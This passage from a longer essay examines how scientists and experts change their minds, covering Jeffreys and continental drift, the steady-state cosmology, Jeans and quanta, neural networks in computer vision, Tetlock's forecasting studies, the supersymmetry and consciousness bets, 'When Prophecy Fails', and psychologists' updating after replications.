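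The section on drift in the 1970 edition of Jeffreys's textbook *The Earth* was "virtually unchanged", according to the Linda Hall Library, despite what geologists had found in the 1960s. He thought that the evidence for drift came mainly from fossils and could be explained without moving continents, and that the magnetic studies were full of errors. The geophysicist Cinna Lomnitz says in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* that the same edition adopted Lomnitz's own model of how rock deforms, and so "unwittingly opened the door to plate tectonics". If so, Jeffreys had weakened the main argument against drift without reconsidering his rejection of it.

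### The steady-state universe

In 1948 Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed the steady-state theory, a rival to the big bang in which the universe has no beginning and always looks much the same on a large scale. They accepted that the universe is expanding, so they supposed that new matter appears everywhere to keep it from thinning out, at a rate of a few hydrogen atoms per cubic metre every million years.

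Dennis Sciama, a Cambridge physicist, defended the steady-state theory for more than a decade. In *Interview of Dennis Sciama* (Lightman, 1989), he says he thought the theory was worth trying to save because it was simple and made definite predictions, though he wasn't convinced it had to be true. He also had reason to be wary of evidence against it. Astronomers had once reported that distant galaxies differ from nearby ones in a way the theory ruled out, but they withdrew the finding after Sciama, Bondi and Gold criticised it (*Sciama, Dennis William*).

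Radio astronomy produced a more durable problem. Suppose that radio sources are spread evenly through ordinary, non-expanding space. A source's apparent brightness S falls with the square of its distance, so the sources brighter than S are those within a distance proportional to 1/√S. Their number grows with the cube of that distance:

$$N(>S)\propto S^{-3/2}$$

If radio sources were spread evenly through a static universe, lowering the brightness limit tenfold would multiply the number counted by about 32. Expansion dims distant sources, so a steady-state universe should give a smaller increase. But Martin Ryle's group in Cambridge found a larger one. Rees, in *Cosmological evidence from QSOs and radio galaxies*, reports that the count of bright sources varies as the brightness limit to the power of about −1.8, which gives a 63-fold increase. The excess of faint, distant sources suggested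 that the universe had been different in the past.

Ryle's counts were controversial at first, and steady-state supporters had reason to wait. Kragh (2012), in *Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models*, dates the serious conflict with the theory to the late 1950s and says that a few years later nearly all radio astronomers considered the evidence conclusive. Rees lists four surveys by other groups, published from 1964 to 1968, that agreed with the Cambridge counts.

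Sciama tried to explain the counts by proposing that many of the sources were inside our own galaxy and happened to be scarce near the Earth. A local shortage would remove bright sources from the count and make faint ones seem too numerous. After astronomers discovered quasars in 1963, he extended the idea to some of them. But he accepted that any quasar with a measurable redshift, a stretching of its light that increases with distance in an expanding universe, was far away. Hoyle and the astronomer Geoffrey Burbidge did not accept this.

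Sciama and his student Martin Rees then compared the redshifts and radio brightness of 35 quasars. According to the interview, they originally meant to defend the steady-state theory. The result was clearly incompatible with the theory, and Sciama gave it up in 1966. *Sciama, Dennis William* describes the conversion as complete, although he regretted losing a theory he found beautiful. In his 1971 textbook, he dismissed the steady-state theory briefly and concentrated on the big bang.

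In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected faint microwaves coming equally from all directions, which other physicists immediately interpreted as radiation left over from a hot early universe. Kragh says that this "killed an already dying theory", the steady-state model. The evidence from quasars is less well known, but it mattered more to Dennis Sciama, a supporter of the model. *We Shall Have to Make the Best of It*, a dissertation on his conversion, treats quasars as the deciding evidence. It also describes how he tried for several years to save the model with extra assumptions before he abandoned it.

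Hoyle seemed to change sides even earlier. In October 1965, the newspaper report *Astronomy Theory Dropped* (Papers Past) announced his "recantation" in *Nature*, but added that he had not fully committed himself to the big bang. In the 1990s he, Burbidge and Jayant Narlikar developed a "quasi-steady-state" theory, in which the universe grows over the long run while repeatedly expanding and contracting. They said in *Physics Today* (1999) that they had found another explanation for the microwave background and the amount of helium in the universe, two of the main pieces of evidence for the big bang.

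The new quasi-steady-state theory also had trouble with radio sources. Under the theory, light emitted when the universe was larger would reach us blueshifted, with its wavelength shortened. Wright (1994), in *Comments on the Quasi-Steady-State Cosmology*, calculated that 75–90% of the sources in the brightest relevant sample should be blueshifted, and concluded that the theory did not fit the observed universe.

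Sciama and Hoyle reached different conclusions because they disagreed about one auxiliary assumption, the distance of the quasars. To someone who trusted redshifts as a measure of distance, 35 quasars refuted the steady state, but otherwise they were little evidence either way. Kragh also notes that Hoyle was willing to modify the theory, while Bondi and Gold's stricter version allowed almost no changes. A flexible theory is easier to keep, and its defenders may not notice that they have given up much of what first made it attractive.

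Supporters of the big bang also adjusted their theory, because it too had predicted fewer faint sources than astronomers found, according to UCLA's *Errors in the Steady State and Quasi-SS Models*. They assumed that radio sources were unusually common one to three billion years after the big bang, which the page calls "winning ugly". Steady-state theorists could not assume this without contradicting their claim that the universe always looks the same. The counts therefore damaged the steady-state theory much more, although neither theory had predicted them.

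### Jeans and the quantum

The English physicist James Jeans changed his mind about an experimental fact that he had known for years. The radiation inside a closed oven at a given temperature has finite energy, but nineteenth-century physics implied that the energy should be infinite. According to the equipartition theorem, each way the radiation can vibrate should have the same average energy, and there are infinitely many ways, at ever higher frequencies. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements, and he derived it by treating energy as coming in packets, or quanta, of size ε = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant.

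Jeans did not think that this required new physics. He suggested that radiation never reaches equilibrium because the high-frequency vibrations take up energy too slowly for anyone to notice. According to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, most leading theorists also saw no need for energy quanta in the first years after Planck's discovery. Klein (1966) explains that Planck could accept neither Jeans's defence of the old physics nor Einstein's more radical proposal that light consists of separate particles.

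At a conference in Brussels in 1911 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré complained that Jeans could fit any result by choosing suitable rates for the flow of energy. Poincaré then asked whether some other theory, without quanta, might produce Planck's formula. The proof that he published in 1912 starts with a resonator, an idealised vibrating object. Let w(η) be the probability, before temperature is taken into account, that its energy is near η. Let α be inversely proportional to temperature. The average energy then follows from a single function, Φ:

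$$\Phi(\alpha)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha\eta}\,w(\eta)\,d\eta,\qquad \bar{\eta}=-\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\Phi(\alpha)$$

If all energies are equally likely, w is constant, Φ is proportional to 1/α and the average energy is 1/α. That is the old equipartition result. Poincaré worked in the opposite direction, from the observed average to the probabilities. Planck's formula gives an average of ε/(e^{αε} − 1), which requires

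$$\Phi(\alpha)=\frac{1}{1-e^{-\alpha\varepsilon}}=1+e^{-\alpha\varepsilon}+e^{-2\alpha\varepsilon}+\dots$$

Each term comes from a single energy (0, ε, 2ε and so on). Since only one w can produce a given Φ, the resonator can have only those energies. Poincaré also argued that small measurement errors would not remove the need for such jumps, because any law that keeps the total radiation finite requires one.

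By 1913 Jeans was defending quanta in public, and the following year he published *Radiation and the Quantum-Theory*, a report that did much to introduce British physicists to them. The report calls the finite energy of radiation the "simplest crucial test" of Newtonian mechanics, and finds the two incompatible. Among the objections still to be discussed, it lists the possibility that radiation never reaches equilibrium, which had been Jeans's own position.

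The episode is an unusually good candidate for a conversion by argument, and *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991) connects it to the question of whether scientists convert at all. But Poincaré's proof cannot have been sufficient by itself, because it assumes equilibrium, which Jeans had denied. Other evidence was also arriving. Quanta helped to explain how solids store heat and how light knocks electrons out of metals, and in 1913 Niels Bohr used them to explain the spectrum of hydrogen. Poincaré had shown that the old physics and the new could not be comfortably reconciled, and Jeans's remaining alternative, slow-moving energy in an oven, looked unattractive because it explained none of these other results.

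No scientist who held out makes an equally clear comparison with Jeans. Lord Rayleigh, who had derived much of the same classical law, wrote in 1911 that he did not like the quantum solution, but Poincaré had not yet published the proof. Planck resisted the idea of light particles, which the proof did not establish.

### Neural networks in computer vision

For many years most researchers in computer vision, the field that tries to make computers recognise what is in an image, expected little from neural networks. These are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules an expert has written. Vision researchers believed that people had to design the important parts of a system by hand. One of the sceptics was Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton had championed neural networks for decades, and Malik recalled in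 Communications of the ACM telling him that convincing the field would require results on the real-world image collections it used.

In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it failed if none was right. They report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that their entry failed on 15.3% of pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network failed on only 18.2%, so averaging explains little of the lead.

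The organisers released preliminary results on October 8, according to ImageNet (2012), and the entrants discussed them at a workshop four days later. Malik remembers that everyone was impressed but not everyone was convinced. Some asked whether the success would extend to object detection, which also requires a program to locate each object. Others doubted that different groups could reproduce the result. There was also a theoretical worry that the training method could get stuck on a mediocre solution without anyone knowing.

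The question about detection was fair, because labelled images for that task were scarce and the network had needed 1.2 million pictures to learn from. The obvious test was PASCAL VOC, a benchmark researchers used to compare detection systems. Progress on it had been slow since 2010.

Malik's own group at Berkeley ran the test. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) presented R-CNN in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. The system used an existing method to pick out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, ran each through a neural network and passed the output to a conventional classifier. Because labelled images were scarce, they trained the network on ImageNet and then adjusted it with the smaller PASCAL collection.

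Detection scores range from 0 to 100% and reward a system for finding objects without raising false alarms. On the 2010 version of PASCAL, R-CNN scored 53.7%, while the best earlier system scored 40.4%. Girshick and colleagues also compared R-CNN with a more similar system, which selected regions in the same way but used hand-designed features and scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% even without an extra step that corrected the position of its boxes, so most of the improvement must have come from the network. The researchers submitted each main version to the official test server only once, so they could not tune the system to the answers.

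Malik says opinion changed "within a year or two" of the workshop. Theorists still had no convincing proof that the training method was reliable, but Malik was content to leave that problem to them while experimenters carried on. Many groups could now get the method to work, so the missing proof no longer seemed a good reason to avoid it.

Malik gave his account several years later, and he says only that he likes to think the conversation with Hinton helped inspire the ImageNet entry. But the R-CNN paper, which he co-wrote about a year after the workshop, already described the dispute there and presented the system as an answer to it. No holdout of the stature of Jeffreys or Hoyle is well documented in this case. One reason may be that vision researchers could try the new method themselves within weeks, while geologists could not repeat the history of the Pacific in an experiment.

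### Are successful predictions especially persuasive?

Some philosophers hold that a theory deserves more credit for predicting an unknown fact than for explaining a known one. The historian of physics Stephen Brush set out to learn whether scientists give this extra credit. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, lists several possible cases, including the bending of starlight by the Sun.

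Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit and predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by a certain amount, which British astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Brush found that physicists generally gave the starlight no more weight than Mercury's orbit, which suggests that novelty was not decisive. Some considered Mercury the better evidence. Astronomers had tried for decades to explain its orbit in other ways and failed, whereas nobody had had time to look for another explanation of the starlight.

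In *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, Brush (1999) distinguished empirical reasons for accepting the theory from social and aesthetic ones. A few leading physicists adopted Einstein's earlier, special theory because they admired its mathematics, and their enthusiasm and prestige persuaded others to work on it. The eclipse then made physicists everywhere take general relativity seriously. On this account, a striking prediction is very good at drawing attention to a theory, without necessarily persuading scientists to accept it. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén made several correct predictions about electrically charged gas in space, but many colleagues still did not accept the ideas behind them.

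In his wider survey of twentieth-century science, Brush found that theories usually won acceptance through a mixture of successful predictions and better explanations of old facts. The evidence in the four conversions was similarly mixed. Wilson wanted to explain ridges that oceanographers had already mapped, and Jeans had known the facts about radiation for over a decade. The Lamont scientists saw a prediction succeed, and Sciama saw one fail.

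It seems more useful to ask how easily a theory could have accommodated a different result than to ask when the result became known. Philosophers who favour novel predictions have a good reason, since a theorist can adjust a theory to fit known facts but not undiscovered ones. But general relativity matched the known figure for Mercury's orbit, and Einstein had nothing in the theory he could have adjusted to produce that match.

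Larry Laudan, with Arthur Donovan and Rachel Laudan, organised a broader test of what philosophers say about science. Their book *Scrutinizing Science* (1988) restated claims by Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and others as specific statements, which historians compared with episodes from several sciences. The case studies supported the claim that scientists often leave anomalies, or results that a theory should explain but cannot, unresolved for years without giving up the theory. Astronomers had treated Mercury this way, and it is hard to see what else they should have done until an alternative appeared. The existence of an anomaly is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will convert.

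### What the persuasive evidence had in common

Five features recur in these conversions, but only the computer vision case comes close to having all of them.

| Feature | Continental drift | Steady-state universe | Quantum theory | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise result that the old view could not absorb cheaply | Symmetrical stripes with the predicted spacing | Redshifts and brightness of 35 quasars | Finite radiation, with Poincaré's proof | 53.7% against 40.4% on PASCAL |
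| Independent lines of evidence that agreed | Lavas, sea floor and sediment cores | Radio counts, quasars and microwaves | Heat in solids, electrons from metals, spectra | Two benchmarks and several groups |
| Test that the sceptic had named | No | No | No | Yes |
| Data from the sceptic's own group | At Lamont, but not for Wilson | Yes | No new data of his own | Yes |
| Usable replacement theory | Sea-floor spreading | Big bang | Only in part | Neural networks |

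The first row matters most, but how easily someone can explain a result away depends on what else they believe. Sciama could not explain away the quasars without denying their distances, which he was unwilling to do. Hoyle denied the distances and kept looking for alternatives. To accept the magnetic studies, Jeffreys would have had to give up a law of rock deformation that he had used for years, and it was easier to suppose that the studies were wrong. To predict whether a result will convert someone, we therefore need to know which assumption they would blame for it and how much they would mind losing that assumption.

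Scientists find it harder to explain away a result when independent measurements agree. Sciama could suppose that radio sources happened to be scarce near the Earth, but that would not explain the microwave background. The measurements must be able to go wrong separately, because four surveys that share a faulty method are little better than one.

Sceptics who name a test in advance have fewer excuses for dismissing its result. Malik had asked for results on real-world images, and after ImageNet some members of the field asked for detection as well. The new demand was specific, concerned a real gap in the evidence and took only about a year to meet, though an impatient supporter of neural networks might have accused them of changing the test. If the request had been only for "more evidence", the dispute could have continued much longer.

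Sceptics also find it hard to dismiss data from their own group, because they know how the group collected it and cannot easily blame an unwelcome result on the other side's carelessness or bias. Sciama and Malik both changed position after work by their own students or colleagues. Their cases may not generalise, since the best evidence for continental drift came from Ewing's own observatory and apparently did not persuade him.

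A replacement theory does not have to be complete to win converts. Jeans accepted quanta more than a decade before physicists had a full quantum mechanics, and Malik accepted neural networks without knowing why their training worked so well. But both could use the new approach to solve problems that the old one could not. A lack of alternatives may also have helped opponents of continental drift keep their position. In *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, Vine (1966) wrote that the lack of a plausible mechanism had been one of the main obstacles to drift during more than forty years of controversy. Wilson had already been a convert for two years when he called convection currents inside the Earth "a new and better mechanism" in *A possible origin of the Hawaiian Islands* (1963).

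These four cases were chosen because someone famous changed sides, so they cannot show how often evidence with these features fails. All four converts also ended up with the winning theory, and a conversion to a wrong theory would have attracted fewer historians. Wilson had one in 1960, when he gave up fixed continents for an expanding Earth, which explained the ridges but was wrong. If Sciama had abandoned the steady state when astronomers first reported that distant galaxies looked different, he would have reached the right conclusion about fifteen years early, but from a result that they later withdrew.

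## What do experts do when their own forecast fails?

Historians reconstruct most changes of mind after a dispute has ended, when it is too late to measure how confident anyone was beforehand. Starting in the 1980s, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded experts' confidence before the outcomes were known. He collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a country becoming more democratic, becoming less democratic or staying as it was.

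### How far should a miss move an expert?

For some questions Tetlock also set up what he called reputational bets. Before the outcome was known, each expert stated:

- how likely it was that their own understanding of the situation was correct, as opposed to the most influential rival view;
- how likely each outcome was if their own view was correct;
- how likely each outcome was if the rival view was correct.

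The last two answers supply the likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule gives the confidence the expert should have afterwards. Suppose an expert is 75% confident in their own theory, and an outcome occurs that they had called 20% likely under that theory and 60% likely under the rival. The likelihood ratio is one third, so their odds should fall from 3:1 to 1:1, or 50% confidence. Tetlock later asked the experts how confident they now were and compared their answers with what the rule required. The experts had little reason to object to this standard, because they had supplied every number in it. Anyone who thought an outcome had no bearing on their theory could have given it the same probability under both views, and the rule would then have required no change.

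Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that, among experts who had been surprised, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs made 19%. In the example above, a typical fox would drop from 75% to about 60%, and a typical hedgehog only to about 70%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident instead of less.

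Experts were more willing to raise their confidence after a success than to lower it after a failure, so their confidence could grow even when the evidence was balanced. If a success justifies raising confidence from 50% to 75%, an equally informative failure should bring it back to 50%. An expert who accepts the success in full but makes only 19% of the correction for the failure ends at about 70%.

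### Seven ways to explain a miss

Tetlock used the term "belief-system defence" for an argument that protects a view after a forecast based on it has failed. His *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how well these defences work. Among experts whose forecasts had failed, those who relied heavily on such defences tended to keep their confidence, while those who did not use them tended to lower it. The experts who had been most confident at the start used these defences most.

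The book describes seven defences. In 1988 some of Tetlock's experts predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years, but the party lost power in 1991. Several of them replied that a coup by hardliners had almost succeeded that August. The table's other rows show how someone could have used the remaining six defences for the same forecast.

| Defence | Example | What would support it |
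|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The forecast assumed that hardliners would run the party | The expert stated this condition beforehand |
| Outside shock | Revolutions in Eastern Europe upset everything | The shock is something the theory never claimed to explain |
| Almost happened | The coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded | People with no stake in the forecast agree that it was close |
| Wrong only on timing | Authoritarian rule will return | The expert gives a new deadline, and signs to look for before it |
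| Unpredictable world | Nobody can forecast politics five years ahead | The expert said so earlier, and gave the outcomes similar probabilities |
| The right mistake to make | Overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it | The expert had said which error would be worse |
| Improbable things happen | Reform had a 20% chance, and such chances do come up | Events the expert calls 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time |

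Tetlock stressed that any of these can be correct. Coups do fail by narrow margins, and a forecaster who gives events a 20% chance should expect some of them to happen. A well-reasoned forecast can also turn out wrong. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes a passage from a later book of Tetlock's about the American intelligence agencies' mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that the judgement was both reasonable and wrong. But he also found correctable errors, and fixing them would have made the agencies less certain.

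One way to tell a good defence from an excuse is to ask whether the expert would have accepted the same argument after a success. An expert who calls politics unpredictable only after a miss is applying a double standard. Similarly, if the coup nearly succeeded, the experts who had predicted reform were nearly wrong and should have become a little less confident too. Tetlock found that people seldom volunteer that they were almost wrong.

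It also matters when the expert first made the argument and whether, as Lakatos demanded, it leads to a new prediction. A condition stated in advance is part of the forecast, but anyone can invent one afterwards. When LeCun complains about leaky sandboxes, he is claiming that the conditions were not met, so the same questions apply. The timing defence is harder to judge. Russia did become more authoritarian again, but not under the Communist Party or within five years, so whether those experts were early or wrong depends on which part of their forecast they meant.

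"The right mistake to make" differs from the other defenses because it justifies a decision but not the belief behind it. Someone may have had good reason to prepare for a stronger Soviet Union than the one that existed, but they were still wrong about its strength and should revise their theory.

One failed forecast rarely shows whether an expert's defence of it is true, but a long record can. If bad luck explains the expert's failures, good luck should explain about as many of the successes. An expert who has been "almost right" nine times in a row probably has a bad theory.

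### The supersymmetry bet

Supersymmetry is the theory that every known type of particle has a partner that nobody has yet detected. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a giant accelerator near Geneva, to find some of these partners. They reasoned that quantum effects should make the Higgs particle enormously heavy unless something cancels them out. Partner particles would do this neatly if they were not much heavier than the Higgs, and the LHC should be able to produce particles that light.

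In 2000 a group of physicists in Copenhagen bet on whether experimenters would detect at least one supersymmetric particle within ten years, according to Nautilus' *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016). The LHC had only just begun running at high energy when the ten years were up, so in 2011 they extended the bet by five years. The "yes" side was in effect saying that the conditions for the test had not been met. This was a good defence, since the collider could not have found any particles before it was running.

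The new deadline was June 16, 2016. Everyone was free to change sides before then, but few did, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy (2016), which hosted the settlement. Quanta Magazine (2016) reports that 20 physicists had signed "yes" and 24 had signed "no", and each loser owed a bottle of cognac worth at least $100. On August 22 Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who had signed "yes", handed his over. Five days earlier the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek had conceded a separate $1,000 bet on the same question, as reported in Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016). That bet had also been extended by a year because of delays to the collider.

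The losers paid without disputing the terms, but they and the winners disagreed about what the result meant. Gerard 't Hooft, who had bet against supersymmetry, argued that experiments at the LHC should have found something if the case for the theory was sound. Stephen Hawking, who had not signed the bet, agreed. Supporters replied that a more powerful accelerator would find the particles, according to The National, which also quotes Arkani-Hamed's complaint that after thirty years "we have not made one correct prediction that they have seen". In *Not Ever Wrong*, the mathematician Peter Woit, a persistent critic of the field, took the losers' speeches as a sign that nothing would make them give up.

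Whether Woit was being fair depends on what the losers believed before the result. Finding a partner particle would have proved supersymmetry, so the probability a person should give the theory after the search has failed is:

$$P(S\mid \text{not found})=\frac{P(S)-P(\text{found})}{1-P(\text{found})}$$

Here S is the claim that supersymmetry is true. A physicist who thought a discovery was 50% likely and the theory 80% likely should have lowered their confidence in the theory to 60% when no discovery came. One who gave a discovery the same odds but began 95% confident in the theory should have dropped only to 90%, and could pay for the cognac and remain a firm believer. We can't tell from the bet which of these physicists a given loser resembled, and signing it may have reflected less conviction than it seems. Arkani-Hamed told Symmetry, in *Winners declared in SUSY bet*, that he normally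 refuses such wagers and joined this one because the atmosphere in the restaurant was so jovial.

Supporters can keep supersymmetry by appealing to higher energies, but the heavier the partner particles are, the weaker the original argument for expecting them at the LHC becomes. Heavier partners cancel the quantum effects on the Higgs less neatly, so the theory relies more on a lucky coincidence to make up the difference. Roughly speaking, doubling the partners' mass means the coincidence has to be four times as precise. The position would be easier to test if its supporters named a mass beyond which they would abandon the original argument.

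### The wager on consciousness

The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a vaguer bet with the philosopher David Chalmers in June 1998, in a bar in Bremen, according to New Scientist (2018). Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* reports that Koch wagered a case of wine that researchers would discover a "clear" pattern of brain activity underlying consciousness within 25 years.

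Koch conceded in New York in June 2023. He handed over the wine and proposed the same bet for another 25 years, as Science 2.0's *25 Years Later, Consciousness Wager Settled* reports. He had changed the date of his forecast but still believed that the pattern exists. When a deadline passes, people have to admit that their forecast failed, but they can keep believing the claim behind it. Chalmers's win also didn't establish his own best-known view, that finding such a pattern would still leave unexplained why people have experiences at all, because the two men had bet only on whether anyone would find it in time.

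The evidence that settled the bet came from Cogitate, an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree run a study together and agree in advance which results would support each side. Cogitate compared two leading theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), championed by the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it through a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Integrated information theory (IIT), devised by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system form a unified whole, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Koch had become a prominent supporter of IIT since making his bet.

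*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Dehaene, Tononi and researchers committed to neither theory designed it together. Before collecting data, they publicly registered the predictions and how they would interpret each result. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and objects, for varying lengths of time. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, or electrodes already implanted in patients for medical reasons.

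| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Activity at the back of the brain shows what a person is seeing | Yes |
| IIT | This activity lasts as long as the image does | Yes |
| IIT | Areas at the back stay synchronised for as long as the image lasts | No |
| GNWT | Activity in the prefrontal cortex shows what a person is seeing | Only in part |
| GNWT | The front of the brain briefly synchronises with visual areas | Yes |
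| GNWT | The network fires again when the image disappears | Generally no |

Both theories failed at something important. IIT is about how parts of the brain are connected, so the missing synchrony was a problem for its central idea. GNWT had trouble because people could plainly see features of the images that left little trace in the prefrontal cortex.

The proponents put their names to the paper, but they did not give up their theories. IIT's supporters accepted that the data did not confirm the third prediction, but argued that the results as a whole favoured them. In their view, the back of the brain had proved sufficient for consciousness, and neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting was necessary. Supporters of GNWT could reply that nobody in the experiment needed to notice when an image vanished, so some people may have been thinking about something else by then. This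 defence again claims that the conditions were not met, but it is better than most because a new experiment could test it by having people watch for the disappearance.

The dispute became more bitter in public. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in September 2023, after the first results came out, when more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

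The design did prevent some excuses, since nobody could claim afterwards that their theory had never predicted synchrony or a second burst of activity. But the agreement covered only what would count as a failure, and each side could still decide how much a failure mattered. The experiment also didn't give the losing researchers another theory to adopt. Geologists who gave up fixed continents could turn to sea-floor spreading, whereas Cogitate's results counted against both of the theories it tested. There were many others (one count in 2024 found more than 200), but the experiment was not designed to choose among them.

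### Does failure make believers more certain?

The popular idea that a failed prophecy strengthens belief usually comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said that aliens had warned her of a flood. It would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, but flying saucers would rescue the believers first. No saucers came and there was no flood. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began trying to convert others, though they had previously avoided attention. In 1957 Festinger used the case in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, which argued that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and work to reduce the conflict.

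Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against Festinger's newly opened papers and the UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date, sending the prophecy to magazines, planning a book and trying to win over local teenagers. After the prophecy failed, the group broke up. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. She later became a spiritual teacher under another name, and none of the 24 volumes of her teachings that Kelly examined defends the prophecy.

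The researchers had also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The book presents this message as a prime example of believers explaining away a failure. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens.

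Kelly also points out that later studies of other groups mostly failed to find the effect. A Pentecostal group kept its beliefs after its predicted apocalypse did not come in the early 1960s, but it did not begin recruiting. A Baha'i group became smaller and less enthusiastic after a failed prediction. Some scholars of religion still argue that such groups usually survive, but many of their examples are weak. Kelly found that, of five supposed survivors in an influential 1985 review, two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many of its members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Groups that vanish are also harder to find and study.

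Kelly's evidence is strongest against the claim that Martin's followers stepped up their recruiting. The claim that they abandoned their beliefs needs a qualification, because Martin and her two most important followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, continued to believe in aliens and psychic messages, and Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. Kelly replies that such ideas were common in UFO circles and that Festinger's theory concerned the prophecy itself. That is a fair answer to Festinger. Still, Martin and the Laugheads gave up the dated prediction but kept the worldview that had made it seem plausible, as people with far more respectable theories also do.

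Dissonance theory may well survive, since psychologists have tested it in many laboratory experiments that do not depend on Martin's group. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the theory. But the book is poor evidence that people generally become more confident when they are proved wrong. Tetlock's results suggest that some experts do become more confident on some questions, while most change their views too little.

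### When the finding belongs to someone else

In the 2010s, large teams began repeating well-known psychology experiments, which gave psychologists an unusual chance to study how they change their own minds. Three of these projects tested 51 prominent findings and confirmed only 55% of them. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured what psychologists believed before and after such results came out.

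In the first phase, 1,820 psychologists each read summaries of three published studies, from a pool of 35 that other researchers were about to repeat. For each study they estimated the effect's size and the probability that it was more than trivial, which McDiarmid defined as a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. They returned 12 to 18 months later, read a summary of the replication and gave new estimates. The final analysis covers 1,096 people.

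McDiarmid then calculated how far each of them should have moved. The model treats the person's first estimate as a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the replication as another with mean *d* and standard error *s*. It combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

$$\mu=\frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^{2}+d/s^{2}}{1/\sigma_0^{2}+1/s^{2}},\qquad \sigma^{2}=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^{2}+1/s^{2}}$$

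In McDiarmid's example, someone expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.145. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The combined estimate is about 0.07, and the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 falls to 27%.

When the replication should have lowered the psychologists' confidence, it fell on average from 63% to 28%, compared with 5% in the model. When their confidence should have risen, it went from 68% to 80%, compared with 97% in the model. They therefore made about 60% of the required change after bad news and about 40% after good news, with no sign of the usual reluctance to accept a failure. The shortfall after bad news was still large. Someone who drops from 63% to 28% is treating the replication result as about four times more probable if the effect is trivial than if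 it is real. To drop to 5%, they would have to treat it as more than thirty times more probable.

The psychologists may have had good reasons to hold back. The model assumes that a replication tests exactly the same effect as the original study, and a sceptic might think that the setting or participants had changed too much. But this does not seem to explain everything, because even among people who rated the replication as high-quality and only slightly different from the original, average confidence after bad news was 17%, compared with 4% in the model. The bell curve is another simplification, but people's first estimates would have had to be about 2.75 times more precise than McDiarmid assumed to close the gap.

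Self-protection does not explain much of it either. McDiarmid asked some participants in advance how much they would change their views given various possible results, and they later changed them slightly more than they had predicted. Participants did not judge a replication's methods more harshly after learning that it contradicted them. Those who scored higher on a test of intellectual humility changed their minds a little more, but those who considered themselves experts on bias did no better than anyone else.

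These figures are not directly comparable with Tetlock's. His experts changed their beliefs less than their own stated probabilities implied they should, whereas McDiarmid's psychologists changed theirs less than an outside model implied. The psychologists may also have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to appear open-minded, and 482 of the original participants did not accept the invitation to the second phase. Still, an average drop of 35 percentage points after reading a short summary is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists ignore unwelcome evidence.

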